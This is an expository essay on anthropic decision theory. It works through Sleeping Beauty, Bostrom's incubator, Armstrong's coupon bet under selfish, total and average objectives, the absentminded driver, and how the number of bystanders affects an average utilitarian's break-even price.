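# Selfish and shared objectives in decisions made by copies of one agent

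## The bet, the copies and the kinds of objective

Puzzles about self-location in philosophy and decision theory concern agents who may know everything about the world except who, where or when they are. These puzzles are sharpest when an agent has copies, which are several agents, or several awakenings of one agent, that have the same memories and evidence and cannot tell which of them they are. A machine that duplicated people would make copies, and so would a researcher who woke someone twice and erased her memory of the first waking. Philosophers mostly began by asking what such an agent should believe. A separate question is what she should do when every copy faces the same choice, and the answer depends on whether she cares about herself, all the copies, their average happiness, or a cause they share.

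### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The dominant example in the literature is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, they never wake her again. If it lands tails, they give her a drug on Monday evening that erases her memory of the day, then wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole plan beforehand, but each waking feels the same to her, so she cannot tell which day it is.

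Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, asked how confident Sleeping Beauty should be, on first waking, that the coin fell heads. He set out two quick answers. One is 1/2, because that was her view on Sunday and she learned nothing by waking, since she always knew she would wake. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

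Elga defended 1/3, by a slower route. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin fell tails. Monday and Tuesday would still look alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. Now suppose she learned only that it was Monday. The researchers will wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well leave the toss until Monday night, and a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed has an even chance of heads. It follows that Monday-with-heads is as likely as Monday-with-tails, which is as likely as Tuesday-with-tails, and each gets 1/3. (Nothing hangs on whether the drug exists, Elga added. Beauty only has to believe the story.)

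Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, describes a case similar to Sleeping Beauty but without a sleeper. In an otherwise empty world, a mindless machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in one room, and on tails it creates two people in separate rooms. (Bostrom's labels are reversed here to match Sleeping Beauty's.) In the simplest version, the rooms are identical and everyone in them knows how the machine works.

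This changes the probabilities little, although people in the incubator have no earlier opinion to keep, as Beauty does from Sunday. It matters more for what the copies want. Beauty on Monday has a fairly natural reason to care about Beauty on Tuesday, because she is the same woman a day later, whereas two people a machine has just made in separate rooms may feel no loyalty to each other.

### Two rules for the probabilities

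The answers 1/2 and 1/3 come from two general rules. An agent who follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, and then treats herself as a random pick from the observers who exist in that world. An agent who follows the self-indication assumption (SIA) reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, across all the worlds that her evidence leaves open. For Sleeping Beauty the rules give these probabilities:

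| Beauty's situation | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, on either day | 1/2 | 2/3 |

"SIA" is used in two ways. Bostrom used it for a separate premise, that the fact of one's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist, and he considered adding this premise to SSA. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, follows what has become the more common usage, in which "SIA" means the two combined.

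SSA also needs a reference class, the set of observers from which the agent reasons as if she were randomly chosen. Bostrom argued that the class must exclude rocks and armchairs, because nobody could be unsure whether she was a rock. At that stage of the book, he left open whether it should include gifted chimpanzees and superintelligent computers. Here the class can consist of Beauty's awakenings, or of the people in the incubator's rooms. Under SIA, the choice of class makes no difference as long as it includes every situation the agent might be in.

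The two rules also give different answers when a copy learns which one she is. If Beauty finds out that it is Monday, her probability for heads under SIA is 1/2, because the two Monday rows of the table are equal. Under SSA it rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is odd because the coin is fair and, in Elga's version of the story, has not yet been tossed. Bostrom reached the same two figures in the incubator case, where a person in a dark room sees the lights come on and learns that he is the one the machine would have made either way. Bostrom adopted the SSA figure as his working assumption.

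Armstrong argues that people hold three convictions that cannot all be true: that the chance of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it is still 1/2 after she learns it is Monday, and that she should revise her beliefs in the usual way. Long-run frequencies don't resolve the conflict. Over many repetitions, tails accounts for two thirds of the awakenings but only half of the experiments, so anyone scoring Beauty's accuracy has to decide whether to count awakenings or experiments.

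### From belief to action

Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, developed examples of this kind of puzzle in unpublished work in the 1980s. Robert Stalnaker learned of them from that work and named the problem Sleeping Beauty. Elga's paper appeared in *Analysis* in 2000, but the problem had already come up in economics. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) notes that Example 5 in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) is essentially the same.

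Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to know how to model a decision-maker who forgets. They described one rule of belief that gives each of the three situations 1/3, and another that gives 1/2 to the single waking and 1/4 to each of the paired ones. They called both reasonable and had no firm view on which was right, but they pointed out that a bettor can exploit the halfer, who follows the second rule. At every waking, the bettor offers her a deal that pays $1.10 if the coin fell heads and costs her $1 if it fell tails. She values it at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, a gain of five cents, and accepts. But she accepts once after heads and twice after tails, so her expected result over the whole experiment is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2, a loss of 45 cents.

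This argument for 1/3 assumes that Monday's loss and Tuesday's loss add up to a $2 loss *for someone*. That is hard to dispute when there is one woman with one purse. But if there are two strangers in an incubator, each has lost a dollar, and whether either should care about the other's dollar depends on her values. Armstrong objects that Rachael Briggs and Christopher Hitchcock, in later betting arguments for SIA, take for granted how much each copy cares about the others.

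The absentminded driver, the best-known example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, raises a different difficulty. A man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or whether he has already passed another. If he must choose one action for every exit, his best plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. Yet when he reaches an exit, intending to drive on, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at the second, so turning off seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to drop the plan, even though he has learned nothing he did not foresee in the bar and his tastes have not changed.

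The conflict remains even if the driver can randomise. His best plan is then to turn off with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3, but that plan too can look wrong to him once he is on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein thought it obvious that the driver ought to commit to the best plan, but they did not claim to have resolved the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was no paradox. They argued that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ, but that a careful analysis finds no inconsistency between them.

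Elga deliberately kept bets out of his argument. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a post to a mailing list, instead proposed doing without the probabilities, because of the trouble over reference classes. He imagined an oracle that answers questions in the service of some goal. The oracle is a machine without consciousness, so most people would leave it out of their reference class. It finds every instance of itself that faces the same question, works out for each possible answer what would follow if all of them gave it, and gives the answer with the best result. Dai argued that a person offered a bet on a coin can do the same. She can ask what follows, in the heads worlds and in the tails worlds, if every indistinguishable instance of her accepts, and she need not ask how probable it is that the coin fell heads.

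One reader, Jacques Mallah, objected that she would still need to know how much weight each kind of world carries, and that any reasonable goal would be some function of conscious experiences. Dai replied to the second point that an agent can care about whatever she likes, provided that the goal is neither ill-defined nor self-defeating. This freedom becomes important once the copies' goals vary. The following year, Dai (2002) gave an example in which two copies of one person each choose between prizes. The copies have the same preferences, but their choices interact, and he concluded that anyone who applies SSA there also needs game theory.

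Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the decision-first approach systematic. He circulated a first version of his paper in 2011, followed it with a technical report, *Anthropics: Why Probability Isn't Enough* (2012), and revised the paper in 2017. Most importantly for this report, he argued that Sleeping Beauty is underspecified as a decision problem, because no decision is correct until we specify what Beauty wants, and in particular whether and how she cares about her copies.

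### The coupon bet

His test case is a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, or in each room of the incubator, a machine offers her a coupon at price *x*. The coupon pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Every copy gets the same offer. If the coin fell heads, there is one copy, who loses *x* by buying, and if it fell tails, there are two, who each gain 1 − *x*. The break-even price is the highest price at which an agent with a given objective should buy.

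Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic. Utility is linear in money, so a second pound is worth as much as the first. The seller is an unconscious machine, and the money it receives vanishes, because otherwise a thoroughly altruistic Beauty would have to count the seller's profit as well as her own.

In an ordinary bet, where one person buys one coupon and keeps the proceeds, the break-even price of a coupon that pays £1 on tails is set by the buyer's probability of tails. That would make it £1/2 for someone who follows SSA and £2/3 for someone who follows SIA. Here tails brings a second buyer, so the break-even price also depends on what the first buyer may assume about the second and how the first values the second's winnings.

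Copies reason identically from identical evidence, so in the tails world either both buy or neither does. Even if they decide randomly, they will use the same odds. Armstrong calls such decisions linked. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent may use this link. An agent who follows causal decision theory counts only what her act causes. Her purchase doesn't cause the other copy to buy, so she gives herself no credit for the other copy's coupon. An agent who follows evidential decision theory also counts what her act indicates. Her purchase is strong evidence that the other copy is buying too, and she takes that into account when she decides.

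Beauty can also choose a rule of action on Sunday, before any copy has learned anything. The advance policy is the rule with the highest expected value if she follows it at every waking, with heads and tails each given a probability of 1/2. Choosing it requires no opinion about which copy one is, so it does not depend on SSA or SIA. In the incubator, nobody exists before the toss, so the advance policy is the one that a planner with the copies' objective would have picked then. Theories on which agents should stick to the advance policy whatever they later learn are called "updateless". Dai's oracle follows a procedure of this sort, and Armstrong presents his own theory as the version of updateless decision theory for problems about copies.

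### Identical agents with different wants

It is harder to say how the buyer values the other copy's winnings. Perfect copies can want conflicting things, even though any difference in their desires would seem to be a difference between them. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who live in different countries and believe "my country, right or wrong" with equal fervour. Their beliefs are worded identically but conflict once "my" is replaced with the name of each man's country. The same is true of any indexical preference, meaning one that an agent states with "I" or "my". If two copies of Beauty both think "everything to me", each wants the money to go to herself and not to the other.

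So a description of Beauty has to include her objective, and Armstrong considers four idealised ones. In the simplest, Beauty is devoted to a cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible or raising returns for shareholders, and her own pleasure counts for nothing in comparison. He calls this Beauty "non-indexical" because her aim does not refer to herself. Money that either copy wins goes to the same cause.

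A total utilitarian Beauty values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, counting her own the same as anybody else's. She values a pound because it makes someone better off. An average utilitarian also counts everyone equally but divides the sum by the number of people who exist, which the coin affects. Both have narrower, "copy-altruistic" versions that consider only the copies' wellbeing. A copy-altruistic Beauty may not want Cinderella to have a chocolate bar, but she doesn't mind whether she herself or the other Beauty eats it.

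Devotees of a cause and utilitarians of either sort are common-aim agents. All copies of such an agent rank whole outcomes the same way, and would still do so if each learned which copy she was. Their break-even prices can still depend on which common aim they have.

The selfish Beauty cares only about her own welfare, not that of a duplicate in the next room or of herself on a day she will not remember. Armstrong remarks that Monday's Beauty would not obviously give up one chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three. Her copies state the same objective but disagree about which outcomes are better, so she is not a common-aim agent. Her objective is also the least well defined of the four, because "selfish" has at least two meanings once copies are possible, and they lead to different prices for the coupon.

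## Copies that want the same outcome

Common-aim agents are the easier case, because a copy who serves a cause has little need to know which copy she is. Suppose the coin fell tails and both copies of Beauty buy the coupon. The cause receives two lots of winnings, and Beauty values that outcome at the same amount, V, on Monday and on Tuesday. If she gives Monday a probability of *q* and Tuesday 1 − *q*, her expected value is *q*V + (1 − *q*)V = V, which doesn't depend on *q*.

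She is still uncertain about the coin, but each world now has a single value for each rule the copies might follow, so she can rank the rules using those values and the worlds' probabilities.

*SUDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets this procedure out formally (the letters stand for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory"). A policy assigns an action to every situation in which the agent might have to choose, and a situation consists of everything she perceives and remembers there. Each policy produces some outcome in each possible world, and a utility function scores the outcomes. The agent should choose the policy with the highest value of

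sum over worlds of (probability of the world) × (utility of the policy's outcome in that world).

Copies with the same evidence are in the same situation, so a policy gives them all the same action. The formula does not include a probability of being one copy rather than another.

The people need not be copies, as long as they share one utility function. The post illustrates this with a puzzle from a forum user called Psy-Kosh. An experimenter puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, he asks all of them to name a side of the coin. If it lands tails, he asks only one person, chosen at random. If everyone he asks names the side that came up, the whole world benefits enormously. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe.

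Suppose *n* of the million would answer "tails". If *n* is zero, things go well only if the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/1,000. Otherwise, heads ends in catastrophe, and things go well only if the coin lands tails and the experimenter picks one of the *n*, which has probability 999/1,000 × *n*/1,000,000. The best policy is therefore for everyone to answer "tails", which succeeds 99.9% of the time. Anyone the experimenter asks has strong evidence for heads, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, but this calculation doesn't use that evidence.

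### The price of £2/3

If Beauty serves a cause and her copies buy at price *x*, the cause loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. The expected gain is

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive as long as *x* is below £2/3. At 60p, for instance, the cause stands to lose 60p or gain 80p, so buying is worth 10p on average. At 70p it stands to lose 70p or gain 60p, and buying costs it 5p on average.

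A total utilitarian arrives at the same price. She adds the winners' gains together, so tails again counts double. In the incubator, the tails world also contains an extra person whose wellbeing belongs in the total, but that person exists whether or not anyone buys a coupon, so the extra wellbeing does not affect the comparison. The price is also the same if she cares only about her copies, since they are the only people the bet affects.

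The price of £2/3 matches the probability that SIA gives to tails, so Armstrong calls this behaviour "SIA-like". But the calculation used a probability of 1/2 throughout. The price is £2/3 because the copies buy an average of 1.5 coupons per toss and an average of one pays out, which makes a fair price 1 ÷ 1.5. If tails produced *n* copies instead of two, the fair price would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or 9/10 for nine copies.

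A common-aim agent can sometimes gain by learning which copy she is. If there is a calendar by the bed, Beauty knows on Tuesday that the coin fell tails, so she should buy at any price below £1. A Monday purchase at price *x*, considered alone, is worth 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*, so on Monday she should buy only below 50p. Without the calendar, she needs one rule for both days, and she breaks even at £2/3, where Monday's expected loss equals Tuesday's expected gain.

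The calendar helps because the day is evidence about the coin, but a label that carries no such evidence makes no difference. Suppose the incubator's rooms are marked A and B, and on heads the machine fills one of them at random. The probability of heads with a buyer in room A is then 1/4, and the probability of tails with a buyer in room A is 1/2. A policy of buying in room A has an expected value of −*x*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2, or 1/2 − 3*x*/4, which again reaches zero at £2/3. The same is true of room B, so seeing the letter on the door should not change the most that people will pay.

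### Why a copy should follow the plan

This reasoning takes the point of view of Beauty on Sunday, or of a planner before the coin toss. One could agree that Beauty on Sunday wants her later selves to buy at prices below £2/3 and still ask why, once she has woken, she should do what she wanted on Sunday.

Armstrong's answer is a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency. An agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, make a public promise, have herself tied to the mast like Odysseus, or simply resolve to be consistent and make the effort. Armstrong wants consistency for a reason familiar in decision theory. If an agent's preferences change predictably, others can sell her something now and buy it back later on terms that leave her poorer.

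The exceptions limit when the principle applies. Sunday's Beauty can bind both of her later selves, because both remember Sunday. Monday's Beauty can't bind Tuesday's, because the drug will have erased her promise. Sunday's Beauty also can't bind copies who want different things from her, so the principle doesn't cover selfish copies.

The incubator problem has no Sunday, so the people in the rooms have no earlier commitment to keep. To extend the argument to them, Armstrong adds a principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, agents should decide alike in two problems if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same, however each problem came about. Armstrong can then replace the incubator with a version in which an original Beauty goes to sleep and the machine makes one or two copies of her. She would have committed the copies to buying below £2/3, so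 the people in the incubator should do the same.

He supports the principle with another amnesia drug. Suppose Beauty wakes having also forgotten everything that happened to her before Monday, though she keeps her preferences, her general knowledge and her way of making decisions. Someone offers to restore the lost memories, for a fee, for just long enough to help her decide about the coupon. It seems clear that she should refuse, since it's hard to think of anything in those memories that would bear on the decision. (Her past self, Armstrong notes, would not want her to pay either.)

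Armstrong lists his principles from most to least intuitive, and irrelevant outside details comes after consistency. Someone who rejects this principle would most likely object to the clause about identical probabilities. If a person in the incubator thinks her own existence is evidence for tails, she might say that her problem differs from Beauty's because Beauty always knew she would wake. But then she would have to accept that the history of her case matters to the price, and therefore that the forgetful Beauty has a reason to pay for her memories after all. If she shares an aim with everyone the machine might have made, it is unclear how she would use that information.

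### One coupon for all the copies

A variant of the bet shows what the number of copies contributes. The machine still puts its question to every copy, and their answers still have to match. But if they say yes, it now sells the cause one coupon in total, however many of them there are. The cause loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, so the expected gain is

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

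and the break-even price falls to £1/2.

Tails still produces two copies, with the same evidence and the same aim as before, and a follower of SIA would still say that tails has a probability of 2/3. Only the number of coupons has changed. In general, if a yes from the copies buys *a* coupons on heads and *b* coupons on tails, the break-even price is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The original bet has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. One could also bring the price down to £1/2 by leaving the tails copies with a coupon each and letting the lone heads copy buy two. An extra copy raises the price only if her answer buys something extra. (A copy who used 2/3 as her probability of tails *and* credited her own yes with the whole purchase would pay up to £2/3 for the shared coupon and lose on average, a mistake that a later section examines.)

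### The driver at two exits

In the coupon bet, each tails copy's purchase has the same effect as the other's. The absentminded driver's choices have different effects, because turning off ruins him at the first exit and takes him home at the second, but he wants the same outcome at both. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading of such problems, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation. Its agents have the same interests and act at different times, and they all follow common instructions because the instructions have to be simple or because the agents can't communicate. We can also think of the driver as two agents who share one instruction and one payoff.

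Let *p* be the probability with which he continues at any exit. He reaches home, for a payoff of 4, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the motel, for a payoff of 1, with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so the peak is at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him a payoff of 1.25.

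The difficulty begins when he stops at an exit and asks how likely it is to be the first. Call that probability α. Piccione and Rubinstein write his expected payoff at the exit as

α[4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²] + (1 − α)[4(1 − *p*) + *p*].

The best *p* is now (7α − 3)/6α, or zero if that is negative. It equals the planned 2/3 only when α is 1, meaning he is sure he has not passed an exit already. That certainty is unjustified, because if he follows the plan, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first. This makes α 3/5, and the best probability of continuing is then 1/3, half of what he intended. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the only rule he would not want to revise on the road is to continue with probability 4/9. By the original formula, this rule has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would get on average by tossing a coin at each exit.

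Dai returned to the driver in a later forum post, where a reader argued that the driver can't fix α and then pick the best *p*, because α depends on *p*: it equals 1/(1 + *p*). Substituting this into the payoff at the exit gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53, still below 2/3. According to the reader, the formula is still wrong because it counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, although the trip has only one payoff. The formula would be right for settling side bets offered separately at each exit, but not for deciding how to drive. The driver resembles the copies who share a coupon because he makes up to two choices but gets one payoff for the whole trip.

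The driver can reason at the exit and still keep to his plan if he takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects his "twin-self" there, as Piccione and Rubinstein put it, to turn off with probability 1/3. With α at 3/5, turning off now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every optimal plan passes this test, though they weren't sure the test was the right one. They saw some appeal in the opposite assumption, that whatever he decides now he will decide again at the next exit, and thought neither assumption was valid in every case.

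Aumann and colleagues also defend a standard of this kind, which they call action-optimality. If the driver can randomise, the best plan always meets this standard, though worse plans sometimes do too. If he cannot randomise, no choice in this example meets it, even though always continuing is plainly his best plan. Dai wondered why they did not simply have the driver remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. That seems to be enough for an agent whose copies share an aim.

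The twin-self result extends beyond one driver to games in which every player receives the same payoff. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that if interchangeable players all use the same strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would improve it, then no single player can gain by departing from it alone. So a copy who follows causal decision theory, and takes the others' choices as fixed, has no reason to depart from the best shared policy once she expects the others to follow it.

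The converse is false. In one of their examples, two driverless taxis can each collect people going home or people going to work, and each group is so large that it needs both taxis. The payoff is 1 if the taxis choose the same group and 0 otherwise. If one taxi tosses a fair coin to decide, the expected payoff is 1/2 whatever the other does, so if both toss coins, neither has a reason to change alone. Yet tossing a coin is the worst policy they could share, whereas a shared policy of always choosing the same group would guarantee a payoff of 1. A copy therefore has to compare whole policies, and not just check that she can't improve on the current one by herself.

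### Where the reduction stops

The argument that location doesn't matter works only if both copies assign the same value V to an outcome. Copies whose aims only sound alike, such as selfish copies, assign it different values. If Monday's Beauty gets a single free coupon, that outcome is worth £1 to her and nothing to Tuesday's Beauty. A copy who doesn't know the day has to average these two values, so the result depends on her probability of being the Monday copy.

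The aim also has to be common across worlds. *SUDT* describes a case with only one person. The coin again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, it has landed heads, and the experimenter tells her so. If she says "heads", the world flourishes, and if she says "tails", there is a catastrophe. But before the toss, the experimenter predicted what she would say in this position, and if the coin had landed tails, the world would have flourished only if he had predicted "tails". The formula recommends saying "tails", which had a 999/1,000 chance of success before the toss but is certain to cause a catastrophe in the world she is actually in.

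One reader of the *SUDT* post objected that she might care only about worlds that she inhabits, in which case she should say "heads". The post's author agreed that such a person should say "heads", replying that a person's values are part of the problem and a decision theory shouldn't dictate them. Such a person wants her own world to go well. She would describe that aim in the same words if the coin had landed tails, but she would then be ranking outcomes by a different world. The formula's answer applies to someone who cares about both worlds in proportion to their probability, and only such an agent has a common aim in the sense that the £2/3 derivation needs.

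Copies with the same aims face a different limit. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, each group needs only one taxi. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both go to the same group. Two taxis with assigned roles would always get 2. Identical taxis that can't tell themselves apart have to share a policy, and if each collects the home-bound group with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 1.5, when each taxi tosses a fair coin. The formula still finds the best shared policy here, but labelling the taxis would raise the payoff by half a point, whereas a label made no difference in the coupon bet. The driver loses far more in the same way, because his two selves need to do opposite things. Being able to tell the exits apart would raise his payoff from 4/3 to 4.

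Copies that randomize to split roles can do worse than copies that all choose the same action. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose among three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. To try for the larger reward, each robot could choose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, but then exactly one would choose *b* only about 39% of the time. Their best shared policy is for all to choose *a*.

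Numbers painted on the taxis would solve the problem if each taxi already had a rule such as "number 1 goes to the home-bound group". If nobody has settled the rule, the opposite one scores just as well in the sum over worlds. *SUDT* acknowledges that when several policies tie for best and the people involved can't talk to each other, it may not be clear how they should settle on one.

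## Averaging happiness over the copies

An averager is a common-aim agent too, so Beauty can still rank rules of action world by world, and only the way she scores a world changes. Suppose she cares about the average happiness of her copies, and counts Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people. If the copies buy at price *x*, the lone heads copy loses *x*, so the average on heads is −*x*. On tails, two copies gain 1 − *x* each, and the average of two equal numbers is that number. The expected value of buying is

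1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

and the break-even price is £1/2.

The second tails copy doesn't change the average, because she adds 1 − *x* to the total and one to the number of people Beauty divides it by. With a thousand tails copies, the averager's price would still be £1/2, whereas a total utilitarian's would rise to £1000/1001. At 60p, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10p by buying and the averager expects to lose 10p, although they agree on the coin's probabilities. Armstrong calls the averager's behaviour "SSA-like", and he uses the same principles as before to derive what the copies should do from what Beauty wants on Sunday.

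The result still matches SSA if Beauty has a calendar. A purchase on Monday loses *x* if the coin fell heads. If it fell tails, Monday's Beauty gains 1 − *x* but Tuesday's gains nothing from that purchase, so the average rises by only (1 − *x*)/2. The expected value is −*x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/4, which reaches zero at £1/3, matching the probability of 1/3 that SSA gives to tails once Beauty knows it is Monday. That figure looked odd as a belief, but it makes sense as a price because a pound raises the average half as much in a world with twice as many people.

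### Why average over awakenings?

Armstrong concedes that averaging is more intuitive for two people in an incubator than for one woman on two days. Someone who enjoys herself on Monday and Tuesday would normally say she had two good days.

*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011), a forum post that preceded the paper, describes a case in which the second day might not count. During the experiment, Beauty takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, which she eats immediately. The researchers wake her again a week after the experiment. If the coin landed tails, she ate chocolate on two occasions but remembers only one because of the amnesia drug. If she values the memory of pleasure, the forgotten chocolate does her no good, and she should pay up to £1/2 for the coupon.

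This gives her a reason to pay the averager's price, but not quite a reason to average. Averaging and caring about memories lead to different preferences when the days differ. Suppose Monday's Beauty eats three chocolates and Tuesday's Beauty eats one. The average is two, but the drug has erased Monday, so Beauty remembers one. An averager wouldn't mind which day the chocolates came on, but someone who cares about memories would want all four on Tuesday. The difference doesn't show up in the coupon bet because both tails copies win the same amount.

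The averager's price also depends on whether the tails copies live in the same world. Manfred, a reader of the post, suggested adding a second coin. If the first coin lands tails, the incubator makes one person regardless of the second. If the first lands heads, it makes one person only if the second also lands heads. Of the four equally likely worlds, one has a single heads copy, two have a single tails copy each, and one is empty. Tails copies still outnumber heads copies two to one, but each is alone in her world, so there is nothing to average. The expected value of buying is (−*x* + 2(1 − *x*))/4, and the price rises to £2/3.

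Manfred meant this as a counterexample to a principle that Armstrong applies to selfish copies. Armstrong replied that someone who averages over the people in a world will naturally care a lot about who else is in it. The price still matches SSA, because a person who finds that she exists can rule out the empty world, and two of the three remaining worlds are tails worlds.

### Adding bystanders

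So far, the average has covered only the copies. A thorough average utilitarian would include everyone. Suppose there are *N* bystanders, who exist whichever way the coin lands and have no stake in the bet. On heads there are 1 + *N* people, and buying lowers their average happiness by *x*/(1 + *N*). On tails there are 2 + *N* people, and buying raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *N*). Heads and tails are equally likely, so Beauty breaks even when

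*x*/(1 + *N*) = 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *N*).

Multiplying out gives *x*(2 + *N*) = (2 + 2*N*)(1 − *x*), and so

*x* = (2 + 2*N*)/(4 + 3*N*).

| Bystanders | Break-even price, as a fraction | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 11/17 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 101/152 | 0.66 |

As *N* grows, the price approaches £2/3, which is what a total utilitarian would pay. With no bystanders, tails doubles the number of people Beauty averages over, which cancels the second copy's gain. With 100 bystanders, tails raises that number only from 101 to 102, so the second copy's gain counts almost in full.

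The formula includes the number of bystanders but not their happiness, because they are equally happy whether or not the copies buy. A copy-altruistic averager leaves them out of the average and pays £1/2 however many there are.

### The average and the reference class

SSA behaves in a similar way when the reference class grows. Suppose the class includes the *N* bystanders as well as Beauty's awakenings, and the bystanders know that they are not Beauty. A random member of this class is a Beauty with probability 1/(1 + *N*) if the coin fell heads and 2/(2 + *N*) if it fell tails. When Beauty notices that she is Beauty, she has some evidence for tails, and its probability becomes

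[2/(2 + *N*)] ÷ [1/(1 + *N*) + 2/(2 + *N*)] = (2 + 2*N*)/(4 + 3*N*).

This is the same expression as the break-even price. Armstrong describes the two effects as closely analogous, and in this bet they are equal for every *N*. In SSA, 1 + *N* and 2 + *N* are the numbers of people Beauty might have been, while for the averager they are the numbers of people whose happiness she averages.

Armstrong uses the parallel to explain a puzzling feature of SSA: the boundary of the reference class seems arbitrary, yet moving it changes the probability of a coin toss. If we read the class as the set of people Beauty cares about, it's less surprising that it affects her bets, since people who care about different groups often want different things. Two people with the same evidence should not disagree about a coin just because one includes chimpanzees in her reference class, but they could reasonably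 disagree about what to pay for a coupon if only one cares about chimpanzees.

This helps only if averaging is a sensible way to care about a group. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, many philosophers think it is not.

### People whom the choice does not affect

Suppose the coupon costs 60p. With no bystanders, an average utilitarian Beauty should refuse it. With two she is indifferent, and with three or more she should buy it. She has to know how many bystanders there are before she can decide, even though they gain and lose nothing and might live in another galaxy or have died long ago.

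In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) define separability, a property that average utilitarianism lacks. Let X and Y be two groups of people, either of which might exist, and let Z be the people who will exist in either case. A way of ranking populations is separable if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. Total utilitarianism is separable, so a total utilitarian can ignore Z when comparing X with Y, but an average utilitarian has to take Z into account.

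The usual form of the objection is about creating new people. Adding someone whose happiness is 5 raises the average if everyone else averages 4, but lowers it if they average 6. Since the average includes the dead, whether it would be good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages* calls this the "Egyptology" objection. In the coupon bet, only the number of Egyptians would matter, because buying a coupon doesn't create anyone.

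Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes repairing the averaging view by taking the average happiness at each time and then adding up the averages. He is sympathetic to averaging because the number of future people does not seem important to him, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. Under his proposal, the happiness of the ancient Egyptians no longer affects the value of a new life, but the happiness of people alive elsewhere at the same time still does. *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages* accepts that the repair deals with the Egyptians but still argues against it.

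Applying Grill's proposal to the copies would give different prices to two cases that have so far had the same one. In the incubator case, the two people created on tails exist at the same time, so their gains are averaged and the price is £1/2. In Sleeping Beauty, if Monday's and Tuesday's Beauties count as people who live at different times, each day has its own average of 1 − *x*. The sum on tails is then 2(1 − *x*), and the price would be £2/3.

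Tarsney and Thomas instead show that the dependence on bystanders matters less as the number of bystanders grows. If *N* people have an average happiness of *c*, adding a person with happiness *w* changes the average by (*w* − *c*)/(*N* + 1). When *N* is huge, adding a few more people hardly changes the denominator, so an average utilitarian will rank small additions by the sum of *w* − *c* over the people added. A critical-level utilitarian, who thinks a new life makes the world better only if its happiness exceeds a fixed level, ranks them the same way when that level is *c*.

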